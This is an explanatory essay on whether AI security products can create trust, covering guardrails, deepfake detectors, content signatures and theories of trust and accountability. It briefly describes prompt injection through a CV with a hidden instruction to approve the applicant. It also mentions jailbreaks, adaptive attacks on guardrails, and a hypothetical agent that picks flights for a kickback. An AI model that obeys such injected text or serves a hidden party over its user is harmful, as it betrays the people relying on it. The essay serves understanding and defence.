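# Can AI security products solve problems of human trust?

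## AI security products and the problems they are sold to solve

AI security products are software and services that organisations buy to stop people misusing artificial intelligence, to catch fakes made with it, or to prove where a file or a program came from. Vendors often say they supply trust. Hanspal (2026), in *Proof beats promise*, wrote that "trust must be engineered into the system itself". Critics say technology cannot supply trust by itself. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, argues that companies will build AI systems in their own interest, whatever the technical standards, until governments hold the people behind those systems responsible.

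### What the vendors claim

Hanspal is Chief Trust Officer of DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates. Companies used to assume that a user with valid credentials was safe, as was a machine inside their own network. Hanspal argues that these assumptions fail now that AI systems produce convincing fakes and act without a person controlling them. She wants companies to replace the assumptions with proof of where a piece of content came from, whether anyone has altered a model, and whether an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail or moving money) stays within its intended limits. Without that proof, she writes, "trust does not exist", however advanced the system.

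She includes accountability among the things to engineer. She means tying every action of an agent to a verifiable identity and keeping a record that would survive a forensic examination. Other writers use the word for something that happens between people and institutions. Hoffman (2026), in *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI*, begins with protocols, principles, policy and law.

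Many companies pitch trust as something to be engineered, but their claims vary in strength. Palo Alto Networks' *The Year Ahead* says trust "must be an engineering outcome", Workday titles a piece *Trust Engineering as a New Discipline for Builders*, and GetReal Security (2026) advertises a "trust and authenticity platform". Palo Alto Networks includes a vigilant workforce and human oversight alongside engineering, and grants that a single human error can undermine a perfectly engineered system. Getronics' *How to build trust-based AI security at scale* says trust "must be engineered" directly after a list that is mostly staff training, rules for when people step in, and culture change. Hanspal comes closest to the strong version, in which proof replaces promises, but she writes only that policy *alone* will not solve the problem.

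The label on an AI security product is a poor guide to what the product does. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who helps maintain a catalogue of these products, writes in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product* (2026) that vendors commonly add an AI assistant to a tool that guards an ordinary computer network, then market the result as if it protected AI. He recommends naming the asset that the product protects. Some products protect an AI model or the data going in and out of it. Others use AI to protect people, such as a bank's customers or a school's pupils. Signatures and similar tools don't need AI, since they use cryptography to establish a fact about a file, a machine or a sender.

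### Products that protect a model from misuse

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse.

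Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse the two. It exploits applications that put their own instructions and someone else's text in a single prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve it. David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, including both the recruiter's words and the applicant's.

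In a jailbreak, then, the user works against the developer's rules, whereas the applicant with the doctored CV works against the user. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, draw the line by access. They class a jailbreak as a direct attack, which comes from the system's main user. An indirect prompt injection comes from someone who controls material that the model reads. (Their glossary also has a direct prompt injection, for users who plant the instructions themselves, so the terms overlap at the edges.)

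A guardrail is a control around an AI model that blocks or alters forbidden inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails depend on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into classes, here allowed and forbidden. One example is Prompt Shields, which Microsoft offers to companies that build applications on its cloud. It checks the user's prompt, any documents that come with it, and the responses of outside tools that the model has called. It then returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the request. The customer chooses whether to block detected attacks or only annotate them. With annotation, a request can be marked as detected but not filtered, which means the system let the attack through.

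That setting leaves much of the judgment to people. When the shield flags harmless text, Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to annotation, or exempting "trusted input sources" from the document scan. Someone then has to read the annotations or decide which sources to trust. The two values also can't show whether a user whose prompt looks like an attack had a good reason for writing it.

Microsoft describes the product as able to "detect and prevent" attempts to manipulate a model. David C, however, says that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. He advises buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" it, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool, and that this is again a decision for the system's owner.

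Red-teaming services make authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses, rather than blocking attacks on it. The client provides access to a model or an application and receives a list of the ways it failed. The client still decides which failures to repair and whether to launch the system in the meantime. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) tells buyers of such tests to ask whether their own staff can turn the findings into fixes.

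The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A fixed list of known attacks measures how well a guardrail blocks those attacks. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method to beat it, as a person with a real motive would. The two kinds of test can give very different scores. *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, by Schulhoff, reports a wide gap between the claimed robustness of defences and the success of adaptive attacks against them. Schulhoff has run live red-teaming contests against guardrails and is an open critic of the industry.

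Guardrails dominate this part of the market. Zeltser counts more than a hundred products that cover the data passing through a running model. The Agent Security Index, a directory last updated on 20 November 2026, has only 17 guardrails and 16 red-teaming tools among its 102 entries. Much of the difference comes from how the two sources count. The directory lists each tool under one heading, while most products in Zeltser's catalogue cover three or more areas, and about a third of those coverage claims are for something other than the product's main purpose.

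### Products that use AI to protect people

Fraudsters can now clone a voice or a face, and several companies sell detectors for these copies. Reality Defender's *Identify cloned voices + AI callers live* describes one for call centres, which analyses the audio of a live call and scores how likely the voice is to be synthetic. At a bank, the detector passes this score to other systems, and the bank's own rules determine whether the caller must pass a further check, goes to a different desk or continues as normal. A synthetic voice does not prove fraud, because an AI assistant phoning on a customer's behalf also has one, so the bank has to decide whether to accept such callers.

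Any detector will sometimes flag something harmless (a false positive) and sometimes miss a threat (a false negative). Reality Defender cites a deployment at a bank that covered more than 2.4 million calls and flagged about 1,010 as synthetic speech, roughly one in 2,400. Even if all of those findings were wrong, the false positive rate would be only about 0.04% of calls. But when a threat is rare, a detector can have a tiny false positive rate and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. The bank's counts do not measure what share of the 1,010 alarms were right or how many cloned voices went unnoticed.

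Identity checks for video meetings compare a participant with a known person. According to TechInformed, GetReal Security's product tests whether a participant is synthetic, whether the face matches an identity enrolled beforehand, and whether the match holds for the whole call. It alerts the company's security team to a mismatch, and the team must then decide whether to interrupt a meeting with, for example, a supposed chief executive. When everything matches, the other people on the call still have to judge whether the participant's request is proper.

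In weapons screening, reducing the number of missed weapons can increase false alarms. Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners for the entrances of stadiums, hospitals and schools, including more than 800 schools in 40 US states. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

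A more sensitive setting detects more knives but also sets off more false alarms on laptops, binders and water bottles. Staff have to search a bag for each extra alarm, which could reduce the advertised 70% saving in labour costs compared with metal detectors. When Evolv released a setting meant to find more knives, it told customers that the machines would still miss some, that false alarms would rise and that they might need more staff. A school has to decide how many needless searches it will accept to miss fewer knives before anyone can choose a setting.

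### Products that prove a fact cryptographically

To create a digital signature, software combines a file with the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The check either passes or fails, whereas a detector's score expresses a likelihood.

Content Credentials apply the method to photographs, video, sound and documents. C2PA (2025), the standards body behind them, aims to record a file's provenance, meaning the facts about its history. The camera or editing program writes a set of assertions about the file, for example that someone created, edited or published it. It adds a cryptographic fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so any later change to the file breaks the match, and then signs the bundle. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint, checks the signature, and follows the signer's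 certificate back to an authority on a list that C2PA maintains. Because certificates expire, a separate time-stamping authority can confirm that the signed file existed on a given date. C2PA also keeps a list of those authorities.

A successful check establishes that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer's certificate traces back to the list. C2PA states explicitly that the check does not establish whether the record is true. The assertions are the signer's own statements, so a photograph of a staged scene can carry a valid credential. Using credentials is voluntary, so the lack of one is no evidence that a picture is fake. People must still judge whether the signer is honest, and people at C2PA must judge which certificate authorities belong on the list. To be listed, an authority signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that it meets the rules.

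Hardware attestation gives a similar proof about a running computer. A chip measures the software that the machine has loaded and signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware. A remote customer compares the signed measurement with the expected one to check whether the machine is running the approved version of, for example, an AI model. Hanspal recommends attestation for this purpose, especially where a model handles sensitive data in isolation. The comparison reveals whether the software was substituted, but it does not show whether the approved version was any good or whether the chip's maker can be trusted. Hanspal makes a similar point about AI agents, that verifying an agent's identity does not make its actions valid.

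### Technical faults and trust problems

Buyers of these products face two kinds of problem. In a technical fault, the software does something it should not, as when a guardrail passes a forbidden request, a detector misses a cloned voice, or a flaw in a camera exposes its signing key. In a trust problem, a person or an organisation may deceive, betray or neglect those who rely on them. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask what trouble would remain if the software worked exactly as its designers intended. A perfect voice detector would catch every clone, but a caller with a genuine voice could still lie to the bank. Perfect signatures would expose every altered photograph, but a signer could still attach a false caption to an unaltered one. A guardrail set to annotate could work as intended, but the company could still fail to read the annotations.

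The Evolv case, as the regulator described it, involved both a technical problem and a trust problem. The technical problem was that a scanner missed a knife. The trust problem was that the company told schools, without the evidence to support it, that its scanners would find all weapons. A better sensor would not by itself have made the company more honest in its sales claims.

Attacks on models also often combine human deception with a technical flaw. When a job applicant deceives a recruiter by hiding an instruction in a CV, the deception works because the model cannot distinguish the applicant's text from the recruiter's instruction. Engineers can work on that flaw, but the decision to deceive is up to the applicant.

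Security specialists have tended to define their field around faults and attackers. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue deliberate attacks on AI systems and set aside flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. In 1999, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a similar outlook among internet security experts in *Can Trust be Secured Online?* They named technical failure and malicious attack as the two dangers, and proposed strong security mechanisms against both as the way to induce users to trust the system. Schneier, by contrast, says AI failures will come from outsiders who hack the systems or from the powerful corporations that control them. Those corporations are often the ones buying, configuring and selling the protection.

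Zeltser found a hundred or so products that cover data in a running model, but fewer than a dozen for responding to an AI incident or recovering from one. He considers that work more dependent on people than on technology. Where the catalogue has no product for a need, he advises buyers to create a process "owned by a named person" rather than wait for a product.

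## What trust, assurance and accountability mean

When a vendor says a product supplies trust or accountability and a critic says no product can, they may mean different things by the word. Philosophers, social scientists and security engineers have each defined both terms carefully, but their definitions differ.

### Trust and reliance

To trust someone is to rely on them to act well when they could do otherwise and you cannot fully check or compel them. Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A patient can trust a surgeon to operate on her without trusting him to invest her savings. The question "Do people trust AI?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what they rely on the AI to do, and perhaps also whom they are relying on.

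In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described the relation slightly differently, as A trusting B with C, where C is something A values, such as a child, a reputation or a stamp collection. Nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so they have to let others get close enough to help, which is also close enough to do harm. B usually needs some discretion, but it has limits. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it. Even if the babysitter means well, they have taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to them.

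For Baier, trusting people means counting on their goodwill towards us, whereas merely relying on them can mean counting on their habits, fear or greed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Philosophers often sum up Baier's view by saying that trust can be betrayed while reliance can only be disappointed. As *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, she wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and most later writers ignore the second part. Being let down covers many everyday cases, such as when a colleague promises to check a file and forgets, for which "betrayal" would be a strong word.

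People often keep relying on things they no longer trust. Baier imagines customers who keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food. They may have nowhere else to go, and they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many developers likewise use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The researchers criticise studies, some co-written by employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that measure trust by how often developers accept the code an assistant suggests. A developer short of time may accept more suggestions without trusting the tool any more.

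Checking on people reduces the need to trust them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, beyond some threshold, the more A monitors and constrains B, the less A trusts B. Psychologists define trust less strictly. An influential 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. In practice, people usually combine trust with monitoring. A company that audits its accountant every year still depends on the accountant's honesty for whatever the audit misses.

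Trustworthiness belongs to B, not A. It consists of the qualities that justify relying on a person, organisation or system, whether or not anyone does. These include competence and willingness to do X. People can have good reason to trust someone who does not deserve it. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a person who reads excellent reports of another's performance without knowing they are forged. Someone else may choose a reliable partner by luck, with no evidence. A certificate on a vendor's website gives buyers evidence, but it may not reflect how the vendor behaves.

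### Whether the motive matters

If trust requires goodwill, it is hard to see how anyone could trust a company, which rarely feels any towards a particular customer. In 2002 the political scientist Russell Hardin proposed a definition that requires only self-interest. In a passage from his book quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, A trusts B because A thinks B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously. B has that interest because B wants the relationship to continue. Hardin calls this "encapsulated interest" because B's interests come to include A's.

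If a shopkeeper keeps his food safe in order to keep his customers, Hardin can say that they trust him. Baier would say that they rely on his concern for profit, and trust him only as far as they also count on him not to wish them harm. But Hardin does not treat every strong incentive as grounds for trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book he edited, cites his example of someone holding a gun to another person's head. The gunman has good reason to expect the victim to obey, but does not trust the victim.

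The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Hardin's definition of trustworthiness with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to fantasise about. He fits the definition because he looks after most of their interests to make the relationship last, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A company that runs a free app well so that it can keep collecting users' data raises the same doubt.

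Defining trust as reliance on goodwill also has problems. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Other philosophers therefore define trust without requiring a particular motive. Richard Holton says that trusting people means treating them as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley says that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, for whatever reason. Her definition suits companies, which routinely make commitments in contracts. Margaret Urban Walker even allows that a trustworthy person may act from fear of penalties. If she is right, there is no sharp line between trusting people and knowing that someone will punish them if they fail.

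### Assurance

Most writers on the subject want to distinguish assurance from trust. Assurance is confidence based on checks, constraints or penalties rather than on the other party's goodwill. For example, a pawnbroker can lend without judging the borrower's character because the borrower's watch secures the loan.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi based a theory on the difference between trust and assurance. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) define trust as a cognitive bias in judging a partner about whom one has incomplete information, and assurance as the perception that incentives will lead the partner to cooperate. In *What is Trust to Japanese Companies?*, Wang, Hosoi and Takemura (2007) explain that trust depends on guesses about the partner's personality and intentions, while assurance depends on knowledge of the incentives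 and sanctions around the relationship.

Yamagishi and Yamagishi expected the difference to show up between countries. They assumed that people in Japan deal more often than Americans within lasting networks of mutual commitment, which secure the other party's cooperation. Members who stay in such a network can miss better opportunities elsewhere, and a general trust in other people helps them leave. A survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans supported most of their predictions. The Americans trusted people in general more and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. However, a questionnaire in two countries cannot show that living with assurance causes people to trust less.

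Wang and colleagues add that assurance can be expensive because companies that fix each other's roles and depend on sanctions cannot easily switch to a better supplier. They suggest this may be a reason for low profit margins in Japan but do not test it.

Security engineers use "assurance" in a related sense. An accredited laboratory examines a product against published criteria and awards it an assurance level. Buyers who accept that level rely on the laboratory, which is one reason people dispute whether assurance can completely replace trust.

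### Interpersonal and social trust

Schneier uses "trust" more broadly and distinguishes two kinds. Interpersonal trust is confidence in someone as a person, based on their morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably. It rests on laws and security technologies, which in his view compel people to behave in a trustworthy way. You rely on interpersonal trust when you ask a friend to take a parcel across town, and on social trust when you pay a delivery company whose staff you have never met. Laws and technology can support a parcel service on a worldwide scale, which friendship could not.

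Uber is another of his examples. Driver and passenger know nothing about each other, yet both can expect decent treatment because the company tracks them and they compete for good ratings. The ratings don't quite fit his scheme, because he classes reputation as interpersonal, but here a company collects reputations and shows them to strangers.

Yamagishi would call much of what Schneier calls social trust "assurance". By Schneier's definition, a security product can help produce trust, because security technology is one of the things social trust rests on. Baier would say the same product gives people something to rely on, which she distinguishes from trust. A vendor and a critic can therefore agree about everything a product does and still disagree about whether it produces trust.

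Schneier worries that people confuse the two kinds of trust. They think of a company as a friend when it is a service, and he expects companies to profit from the same mistake with AI systems that talk like friends. He also observes that people sometimes have no choice but to entrust themselves to a powerful body, such as the only police force in town. Baier's shoppers, who have nowhere else to buy food, are in the same position, and Schneier predicts that people will often be in it with AI.

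### Trusted components

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the system's security, whether or not it deserves reliance, so the label can be a warning. A payroll clerk who can change employees' bank details is trusted in this sense even while she is diverting their wages, but an honest stranger with no access to the payroll is not.

Baier also assumes that B can harm what A values, but her definition includes A's confidence that B will not, which the engineering term omits. More trust in the everyday sense is usually a good thing, but to an engineer each additional trusted component is one more thing that can go wrong. For example, the certificate authorities on C2PA's list are trusted components of Content Credentials because a careless or dishonest authority could vouch for an impostor.

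### Accountability

Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for its conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines it as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or organisation, and a forum, such as a manager, parliament, court or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

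The consequences can be informal. Bovens includes among them the damage that publicity did to the career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who went before two courts over allegations of nepotism and corruption. Someone other than the forum can also impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Some scholars define accountability as reporting, explanation and debate, without consequences, but Bovens keeps them in the definition because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information.

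In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in responsible organisations. A company that calls itself accountable may be claiming the virtue without naming anyone who could question the company.

In computer security, "accountability" can mean much less. One definition in the NIST glossary is a property ensuring that an entity's actions "may be traced uniquely to that entity". Another makes people who look after equipment and secret keys answerable to a proper authority for loss or misuse, which is much closer to Bovens's definition. The forensic record that Hanspal wants for AI agents would provide traceability.

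Suppose such a record shows that a certain agent sent £5,000 to the wrong account at 14:02. An investigator knows which software acted if the entry was true when the system wrote it, but protecting a log from later tampering does not correct a false entry. Someone still has to establish which person or company answers for the agent, which may depend on contracts and liability law. That party has to be obliged to explain the payment, and the log may not show why anyone gave the agent access to the money. A manager, a regulator or a court then has to read the record, ask for whatever is missing and decide whether the conduct was acceptable. If it was not, there have to be consequences. Bovens similarly argues that transparency is not accountability by itself, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what an organisation publishes. An audit trail still helps investigators find faults and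 intruders, can support legal action, and gives a forum evidence on which to base its questions.

### Four cases

A shop owner keeps the day's takings in a locked steel box. She relies on the box, and if the lock breaks she is disappointed but not betrayed. She has assurance against anyone who might want the money, because the steel blocks them whatever they intend. The lock is a trusted component because its failure would expose the cash. If she gives her assistant a spare key, she has to trust him, because he could now take the money. She can also hold him to account by asking where the cash went, rejecting his answer and dismissing him. She cannot hold the box to account, though she could complain to the firm that sold her a faulty lock.

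A courier company's customer deals with people she does not know. Parcel tracking, the contract and the driver's wish to keep the job give her assurance, or what Schneier calls social trust. But a driver alone with the parcel between two scans could still open it, so she also trusts the driver a little, probably without thinking about it. Whether she trusts the company depends on the theory. Hardin would say she does if she thinks it values her future business, and Hawley would say she does if she believes it will keep its commitments. Baier would say she must also be counting on some goodwill. If the parcel vanishes, the tracking record may show where, but accountability requires the company to explain the loss to her, or to a court that can award damages.

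Suppose a software vendor signs an update that secretly copies its customers' files. The signature is correct, so the customers have sound assurance about where the update came from, but none about what it does. Those who installed it because of the vendor's good record had reason to trust the vendor, but it did not deserve their trust and betrayed them. In the engineering sense, the vendor was a trusted party all along, because its code could do this damage on every machine that accepted its signature. The signature identifies the vendor as the actor and makes it hard for the vendor to deny having issued the update, but the customers still need a forum to hold it to account.

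An AI agent is a harder case. Suppose a user gives one a payment card and asks it to book a flight. Like the babysitter, the agent has discretion within limits and can exceed them, for instance by buying insurance the user did not want. A spending cap gives the user assurance about the largest possible loss but not about the choice of flight. The agent may choose an airline because the fare is good, or because the airline pays a kickback to the company that runs the agent. Schneier calls an agent of the second kind a double agent. The user's complaint would be against the company. The agent can generate an explanation of its choice, but no court can fine it. Schneier holds that a human is always responsible for what an AI system does, though he allows that this may change.

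### Trusting an AI system or only relying on it

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust an AI system, however well it works. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) sets out their argument that trusting someone means being open to betrayal, which damages a relationship between people who recognise each other as having obligations. A machine cannot be part of such a relationship, so on this view it is a category mistake to speak of trusting one, like feeling betrayed by a car. Baltes and colleagues report further reasons from the literature: AI systems are not conscious, have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the term "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense. He complained that companies would use it for ethics washing, to look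 ethical without changing what they do.

Defenders reply that an AI system is not much like a car. Someone who takes medical advice from an AI system depends on it to pick out what matters in their case, which seems to be more than relying on a boat to stay afloat. Some defenders adapt existing theories of trust to machines. Others accept that trust in AI differs from trust in people but still call it trust.

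Whether people can trust an AI model depends on which theory of trust is right. If trusting something only means judging that relying on it carries little risk, people can trust a model. But they can trust a bridge in the same way, which is why critics reject the theory. On Holton's account, people would have to treat the model as responsible for its actions. On Hawley's, the model would need to have a commitment, and it is not obvious that a trained tendency to follow instructions is one.

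Legal accountability is a better reason than consciousness to keep the word "trust" for people and organisations. A company can sign a contract, appear in court and pay damages, but an AI agent can do none of these on its own account. Consciousness seems the wrong test because a company is not conscious either, yet customers say that companies have betrayed them, and hardly anyone finds this odd. People can still call a system trustworthy, as Schneier does. He means a service whose behaviour, limits, training and biases people understand and which works in the user's interest.

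Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, think both sides define the object of trust too narrowly, because people also trust the institutions, professionals and accountability arrangements around an AI system. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands persons through their relationships, they describe trust as growing through long dealings with a community, not as a property that a developer can certify. They also warn that talk of trustworthy technology can obscure the responsibility of the people behind it.

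Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses an AI system to estimate each customer's risk of illness and raises premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, even if its estimates are accurate, because the insurer gains when they are too high. A more accurate model would not address the customer's objection to the insurer's incentives.

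## The argument that trust cannot be fully engineered

Writers who doubt that technology can supply trust give different reasons. Some come from computer security and others from philosophy, and they seldom set out the whole case in one place. Their reasons fit together into an argument with three premises:

1. Every mechanism depends on makers, operators or components that it cannot itself check.
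2. A mechanism enforces what someone specified in advance, while trust also covers people's intentions and cases that nobody foresaw.
3. A mechanism cannot answer for a failure.

The argument's conclusion is that engineering reduces the need for trust and shifts it elsewhere, but does not eliminate it. Its premises are largely independent. For example, even if an opponent showed that a mechanism could be held accountable for its failures, its users would still depend on the people who built it.

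### A mechanism cannot check everything it depends on

The best-known example comes from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, describes a back door that nobody could find by reading a program's code.

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The Unix compiler for the programming language C was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to translate each new version.

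Thompson showed that such a compiler can carry information that its source code no longer contains. Suppose programmers want it to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The existing compiler would reject the symbol, so they write the number 11 into the source and compile that. The resulting compiler recognises the symbol. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the compiler's binary now contains the number and each version will pass it on to the next.

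A back door can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it made that program accept an extra password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both alterations from the source. A reviewer could then read every line of source for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, yet the login program would still accept Thompson's password.

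Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He could have tampered with other tools in the same way, or with the microcode built into the hardware, where a change would be even harder to find. He suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting a statement that it is clean. The programmer Russ Cox obtained the original code and wrote about it in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023). Cox considers the lecture an early work on supply-chain security, which concerns all the code and tools that go into a product. An AI guardrail also has a supply chain, which includes the people who labelled its classifier's training examples.

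Thompson's moral is too strong, however, because his back door can be detected. David A. Wheeler's 2009 PhD dissertation describes a method he calls diverse double-compiling. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary, bit by bit. If that binary corresponds to its source, the two should be identical, but if it contains a back door that is missing from the source, they will differ. To escape detection, an attacker would have to plant a matching back door in both compilers.

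According to the programming notes *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, Thompson actually planted his back door inside his organisation. A small bug in it made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed. That department reportedly rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which unintentionally removed the back door.

Wheeler's method still requires the investigator to trust that the second compiler and the computer making the comparison are free of the same back door. A match also shows only that the binary came from the source, so someone competent and honest has to read the source. The premise is true of what a mechanism can check by itself, but people can check almost any component by relying on other components, and an attacker then has to corrupt several instead of one.

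### End-to-end encryption

End-to-end encryption is perhaps the hardest case for the view that engineering only moves trust around, because users no longer have to trust the companies carrying their messages not to read them. The sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The phone company and the messaging company pass along text they cannot read, so the contents would stay private even if a criminal bribed their staff or a court ordered them to hand over everything they hold.

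They still depend on the carrier, which can often see who is writing to whom, to deliver the message. They also depend on whoever supplied the app. Schneier (2021), in *FBI/AFP-Run Encrypted Phone*, discusses AN0M, an encrypted phone app popular with organised crime. For three years the FBI and the Australian Federal Police owned and operated it and read everything its customers sent. As the supplier, they did not need to find a mathematical weakness in the encryption. Police forces around the world then announced 800 arrests.

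Users can reduce their dependence on the supplier as well. A developer can publish an app's source code and let outsiders confirm that the app on people's phones was built from it. Few users will check this themselves, so most will rely on the outsiders who did. These users are still better off than AN0M's customers were, because any one of many strangers could expose a dishonest developer.

In *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful* (2020), security consultant Abe Singer and computer scientist Matt Bishop describe a similar change in how computers on a network recognise one another. Computers long accepted connections based on network addresses, which attackers could forge. Cryptography allowed computers to rely on secret keys instead, and therefore on the people who manage the keys and run the machines at each end. Singer and Bishop say that this "merely shifted" trust, and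 that it now rests in more places than before.

Saying that engineering "merely" relocates trust understates the improvement. Forging an address can be easy, whereas stealing a well-guarded key is usually hard, so users can be safer even though they depend on more people. Engineering can also reduce the total trust required, for example by replacing reliance on thousands of telephone company employees with reliance on one software team that outsiders can inspect. The critics acknowledge that engineering narrows trust as well as relocating it, but they tend to dwell on the relocation.

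### Rules, intentions and unforeseen cases

The claim that a mechanism enforces only what someone specified in advance comes mainly from Nissenbaum, who developed it in *Securing Trust Online* (2001) and returned to the theme in a 2004 chapter, *Will Security Enhance Trust Online, or Supplant It?* She considered mechanisms that control access to a system, identify people, or monitor what they do. She argued that even if engineers perfected all of them, people online would not have reason to trust one another, partly because security is designed to keep out the wrong people.

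Security experts worry about outsiders such as hackers and scam artists. Nissenbaum was more concerned about respectable companies that already have permission to enter. They track what people read, collect personal details and fill inboxes with advertising, and firewalls are not designed to stop them. She compared them to people a householder lets in through a locked front door. In the US in 1994, acquaintances committed 44% of murders in which the killer's relationship to the victim was known, and strangers committed 22%.

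The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because strangers might commit a larger share of murders if nobody locked their doors. But it does illustrate that a lock can't protect a householder from guests.

Nissenbaum also argues that trust responds to motives at least as much as to results. She cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler on people who had dealt with the police and the courts. Their reactions depended more on what they took the officials' motives to be than on whether the outcome had gone their way. Web tracking can look harmless or even helpful at first, but people come to see it as a betrayal once they realise how far the company's interests differ from their own. A mechanism that checks whether the company had permission would give the same result before and after that realisation.

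Unforeseen cases are a separate difficulty. Suppose a hospital's software lets nurses open only the records of patients on their own ward. One night a visitor collapses in the corridor, and the nearest nurse needs to know about the visitor's allergies. If the rule has no exception, it does harm in a case its designers overlooked. If the hospital adds an emergency override, the nurse can use it whenever she likes, including to look up a neighbour. The hospital can record each use and ask questions afterwards, but it has to trust her at the time. More detailed rules would cover more cases, but only those that someone had foreseen.

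One reply is that trust only fills gaps in our knowledge. Nissenbaum quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who called trust "merely an imperfect substitute for information". If the hospital knew exactly why the nurse had opened each record, it would have no need to trust her. Nissenbaum answers that to get such certainty, people online would have to accept more surveillance and fewer kinds of activity, and decide beforehand whom to deal with. She thinks this is justified at airports, banks and nuclear power plants, but not for most of what people do with one another.

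The hospital cannot have full information about emergencies that have not happened yet, so Posner's claim that full information would be better than trust does not count against the premise, though it may be true.

Recent AI systems are a more serious problem for the premise. In 2001 Nissenbaum wrote that no technical method could tell a good applet (a small program that a web page loads) from a bad one, and asked how one could exist unless computers could someday discern human values. A language model can now read an instruction written in ordinary words, such as "staff may open a record if a patient urgently needs care", and apply it, perhaps well, to a situation that the hospital never considered. The premise is still true of locks, signatures and fixed rules, but no longer of every mechanism.

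However, using an AI system in this way gives it discretion. The hospital wants this because nobody can write down the right answer for every case, which also means nobody can check beforehand that all the system's answers will be right. The hospital now relies on the model's judgement, and on the company that trained it, instead of on the nurse's judgement. This may be an improvement if the model is more careful than the nurses, but the hospital still depends on people whose work it cannot fully check, as in the compiler example. The model also has to infer the nurse's intentions from what she types and what the records show, and a dishonest nurse can type the same things as an honest one.

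### Who answers for a failure

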